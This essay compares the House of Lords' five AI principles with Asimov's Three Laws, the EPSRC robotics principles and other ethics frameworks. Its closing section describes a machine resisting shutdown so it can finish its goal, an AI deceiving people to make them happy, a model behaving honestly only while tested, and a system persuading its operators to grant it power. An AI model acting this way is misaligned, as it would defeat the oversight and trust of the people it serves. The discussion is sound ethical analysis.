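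The Daily Mail ran a headline saying peers had warned that killer robots might become real if nobody drew up a moral code for AI. Baroness Grender quoted it in the November debate, recorded in Hansard, as the exception to coverage she considered very positive, and said the Committee had been clear throughout "that this was not about robots". That is true of most of the report, but the Daily Mail did not invent the subject, since the Committee had described military AI as perhaps the "most emotive and high-stakes area" of development.

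## How far the comparison holds

Both lists are short, numbered and written in plain language, and both forbid, in some way, harm to human beings by machines.

The Lords' first principle, that AI should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity, has a less obvious parallel in the "Zeroth Law" that Asimov added in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). This law ranks above the First and forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole or to let it come to harm by doing nothing. Asimov's original laws protect people only as individuals, so a robot may not injure one person even to save everyone else. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he had already implied the Zeroth Law in the 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which vast computers do very slight harm to individuals for the greater good.

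The Zeroth Law overrides the other three, so it can allow a robot to kill someone for humanity's sake, which the Lords' first principle does not permit. Both are vague, however. One of Asimov's roboticists objects that you can see an injury to a person but cannot point to "humanity". The first robot to act on the Zeroth Law is so unsure whether it has chosen rightly that its brain fails. The vagueness of the Lords' phrase "the common good" would trouble a company less, because it can describe almost any product as beneficial and few people could prove otherwise.

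### Where the lists differ

| | Three Laws | Lords' five principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | Robots | Organisations that develop or use AI |
| What they forbid | Injuring a human being | Giving AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings |
| Ranking | Each law gives way to those above it | None |
| Harm through inaction | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Obedience and self-preservation | Required | Not mentioned |
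| Deception | Not mentioned | Covered by the fifth principle |
| Intelligibility, data rights, education | Not mentioned | Covered by the second, third and fourth principles |
| Means of enforcement | Built into the robot's brain | Voluntary, with the possible loss of a seal of approval |

Guidelines for developers and rules for a program can lead to opposite verdicts, although Nerdist suggested that the difference between them might be only semantic. Suppose a firm gives a security robot a gun and lets it decide when to fire. If no burglar ever comes, the robot hurts nobody and keeps the First Law, but the firm broke the fifth principle when it switched the robot on. Now suppose a guard controls the robot remotely and orders it to shoot someone. One of Asimov's robots would have to refuse. Clarke (1993) explains in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the First Law prevents people from using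 a robot as a tool for murder. The fifth principle does not apply, because the guard makes the decision.

Asimov's fiction does depend on a rule for people that is not among the Three Laws. Someone has to build the laws into each robot, and Clarke points out that making a robot without them would have to be illegal. The fifth principle is closer to this unwritten rule for manufacturers than to the First Law. Asimov later argued that similar rules are implicit in the design of ordinary tools, which should be safe, do their job and not fall apart. If his laws are read this way, as design advice, they are much more like the Lords' list, but they no longer describe a robot that refuses an order.

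The ranking of the Three Laws is meant to settle conflicts, though it does not always do so in the stories. In "Runaround", a robot has an unusually strong Third Law because it is valuable. When it receives a weak order to approach a source of danger, it circles at the distance where the order and its self-protection balance. The Lords' principles have no ranking. If a hospital wanted to use patient records for research, the common good might favour the project and data rights might count against it, and the list provides no way to decide which should prevail. The word "never" gives the fifth principle some priority in practice, since none of the others is so absolute.

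The Committee had little reason to require obedience or self-preservation, because its report describes AI as "a tool which is already deeply embedded in our lives", and nobody needs to command a tool to obey. But AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language raise the question of whom they should obey, which the Lords' list does not address. One of Asimov's characters asks whether a robot must follow the orders of a child or a criminal. Clarke notes that the Three Laws give a robot's owner no special standing, so a stranger could cancel the owner's orders.

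Three of the five principles have no real counterpart in Asimov's laws. The laws are fair in the limited sense that they protect every human being equally, but they do not require a robot to explain its decisions or respect anyone's privacy, and they do not mention education. Two of the Three Laws also have no counterpart in the Lords' list, so the comparison rests mostly on the First Law and the fifth principle.

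### Two of Asimov's stories

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947) Asimov tried removing the First Law's clause about inaction, which leaves a rule much like the fifth principle.

The story is set at a research station on an asteroid, where scientists sometimes expose themselves to small doses of gamma rays that are safe for people but ruin a robot's brain. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue the scientists and are destroyed, so the manufacturer supplies robots whose First Law only forbids them to injure a human being. When an angry researcher tells one of these robots to get lost, it obeys literally and hides among 62 others that look identical.

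Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, explains the danger. A robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as injuring anyone. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, because its modified law would not require it to act. At the end of the story the robot attacks Calvin, and her colleagues destroy it with gamma rays.

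The fifth principle has no inaction clause either, but whether it has the same loophole depends on what "power" means. If power means ability, the loophole closes, because a robot that can drop weights on people already has the power to hurt them, whatever it intends when it lets go. The company should therefore not have let it work near people without supervision. But this reading would also seem to forbid driverless cars, which can always fail to brake. If power means authority, the loophole remains, because nobody authorised the robot to hurt anyone.

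The story also suggests why the Committee might have been wise to leave out a duty to rescue, although there is no sign that it considered one. The robots with the full First Law were a nuisance because they protected people from a risk those people had chosen to take. An AI system with a duty to prevent all harm would have a reason to watch everyone constantly and interfere with anything dangerous, which would fit badly with the Lords' third principle, on privacy. Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequels to Asimov, which began in 1993, include robots designed without the inaction clause.

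"Liar!" (1941), the story in which Asimov introduced the First Law, tests the ban on deception. A manufacturing fault produces a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Because it counts hurt feelings as harm, it tells people what they want to hear. It assures Calvin that a colleague is in love with her. When she learns that this is false, she confronts Herbie with the fact that it will hurt people whether or not it tells them the truth. The robot can't resolve the conflict, and its mind collapses.

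The Lords' ban on deception departs from Asimov. Nothing in the Three Laws forbids Herbie's lies, and the First Law as Herbie understands it requires them. Other machines in Asimov's fiction also deceive people for their own good. The computers in "The Evitable Conflict" make deliberate mistakes so that people will still feel needed. Clarke reports that in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) Asimov added that a robot should choose truth over untruth if the harm is about equal. A robot would still have to lie whenever the truth did appreciably more harm.

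Putting "hurt" and "deceive" in the same sentence does not bring back Herbie's dilemma if "hurt" means bodily injury, as the Committee probably intended, because painful news then does not count as a hurt. A harder case would be a medical chatbot whose honest answer might drive a patient to self-harm. But the fifth principle applies to the company before the conversation starts, so the company can arrange for a doctor to take over such conversations, an option Herbie lacked.

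### Closer relatives of the code

The Lords' list has a closer relative in the Principles of Robotics, which a group of British experts drafted in September 2010 at a meeting held by two public research funders. One of these was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), after which the principles are usually named. The group published them online in 2011, and they appeared in a journal six years later. In simpler words, they are:

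1. Robots are tools with many uses. Unless national security requires it, nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people.
2. Responsibility lies with people and not with robots. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make sure that they are safe and secure.
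4. Robots are manufactured objects. Nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that they are machines.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Winfield (2011), one of the drafters, presented them as "Asimov's laws updated". Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Principles of robotics* why the group thought Asimov's laws unusable. A robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand orders. Above all, the laws address robots as if they were people, but the humans who design and use robots must be "the actual subjects of any law".

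According to Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the EPSRC group corrected Asimov's Three Laws one at a time. They replaced the rule against robots killing with a rule against people building robots for killing, because a robot is not a responsible party and cannot be told not to kill. Obedience also implied that a robot was a moral agent, so they replaced it with a duty on people to keep robots within the law. They turned self-protection into ordinary product safety, because robots "have no selves". They also deleted a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves, for example with electric shocks, having concluded that nobody should ever arm a robot for that purpose.

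This change of subject from robots to people was gradual. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of "responsible robotics", which Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* sets out alongside Asimov's and the EPSRC's. Murphy and Woods's first law binds the human who deploys a robot, but the other two still bind the robot.

The EPSRC and Lords lists both address people and cover killing and deception, but the EPSRC list is more cautious on each. It exempts national security, whereas the Lords wrote "never". Bryson recalls that most of those present when the EPSRC list was written had pacifist wishes, but that armed forces already used robots as weapons. The group feared it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false, a risk the Lords' Committee took.

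The EPSRC group had more trouble wording its rule on deception than any other. It settled on a ban on exploiting vulnerable users, and said that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it is. By that standard, the bank could keep Sarah, the human-sounding software in the House of Lords report, as long as customers could discover that she was software. This standard is easier to apply than a ban on deceiving people. Some roboticists objected that a robot has to deceive lonely people to comfort them, which is similar to Herbie's reason for lying. Bryson replied that experiments should settle the question, but doubted that deception was necessary, because people become attached to fictional characters without being fooled.

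There is no sign that the Committee copied its list from the EPSRC's, and the wording of its fifth principle comes mostly from the Bishop of Oxford. The two lists are indirectly linked, however, because the Committee knew about the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design of robots, which incorporates the EPSRC principles.

By 2018 there were many other lists of AI principles. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six lists, including the Lords' five principles and the Asilomar AI Principles. They sorted the 47 principles under five headings. Four of the headings come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The fifth, "explicability", means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. The Lords' list was one of four that covered all five headings.

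Floridi and Cowls discuss the fifth principle under autonomy, even though it sounds like a rule against doing harm. Autonomy here concerns how much decision-making people should hand over to machines. They call the principle "narrower" than the other statements on autonomy. It is narrower because it covers only three kinds of harm, but it is stricter about those. Their own rule lets people delegate a decision as long as they can take it back, as a pilot can by switching off the autopilot, whereas the fifth principle forbids delegating the power to hurt even then.

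Asimov's laws fit this scheme only in part. The First Law covers avoiding harm and some of doing good, and the Second keeps people in charge, but the laws have almost nothing on justice and nothing on explicability. The Lords' list covers both subjects, as do most other lists from the same period. However, the scheme's headings are broad enough to hold almost any principle about AI, so the fact that six lists fit them is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

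Floridi and Cowls also found that many of the warnings about harm did not make clear whether the developers or the technology should avoid causing it, or, as they put it, Frankenstein or his monster. Asimov invented his robots because he was tired of stories in which a creation destroys its creator. His solution was to restrain the creation, whereas the fifth principle restrains the developers.

Unlike many other lists of AI principles, the Lords' list mentioned destroying people. Two months before the report came out, The Next Web's *Are Asimov's Laws of Robotics still good enough in 2018?* (2018) quoted a list from the technology firm Cambridge Consultants: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, transparency and fairness. The article suggested that this list did not ban harming humans probably because machines could not yet decide to do so. That reason looks weaker now that a fully autonomous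 drone has reportedly killed Ukrainian civilians, in July 2026. Without its fifth principle, the Lords' list would have looked much like the consultants' list, and probably nobody would have compared it to Asimov's laws.

### Whether a code can restrain a capable AI

Asimov's laws and the Lords' code face the same objection, that written rules cannot control a machine more intelligent than the people who wrote them. The UK Human Rights Blog borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. A sufficiently intelligent machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Similarly, a system built to make people happy might deceive them without any desire to do so, because deception achieves its goal. This is roughly what happens in Asimov's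 story "Liar!".

According to the blog, people also could not prepare for such a machine's methods, because they would not know what was possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to showing an air-conditioned room to someone from the Middle Ages, who would not know the physical laws that make it work. Clarke had similarly concluded from Asimov's own fiction that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots' behaviour.

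The objection that a machine could find loopholes in its rules is strong against the Three Laws, which have to work inside the machine, but weaker against the Lords' code, which the Committee wrote to guide organisations. Under the fifth principle, a company should not put a machine in charge of weapons. If the company complies, the machine has no loophole to exploit. In that respect the fifth principle is better designed than the First Law, because it applies while people still have control.

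But the reply assumes that organisations will follow the code. The blog argued that safety was a global problem, which a few governments and companies could not solve by agreeing on principles. It also quoted Sam Harris's view that unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, and so is likely to come first in a race. A voluntary British code could do little about a foreign developer, or a British one that declined to sign. The Committee partly addressed this by recommending that the Government convene a global summit to agree international norms for AI, but norms would not by themselves remove the incentive to race.

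The reply also assumes that a company can tell what powers it is granting. A model that can recognise a test might behave honestly during it and deceive people later. Its developers could then release it, sincerely believing that they had kept to the fifth principle.

Finally, a rule for people is only as reliable as their judgement, which a capable AI might influence. Yudkowsky thought it "loony" to assume that human minds are secure against a superior intelligence. A system without the power to hurt anyone might persuade its operators that it could safely have that power, and they would then break the principle by granting it. The ban on deception is supposed to prevent this, but the operators would have to notice that the system was deceiving them.
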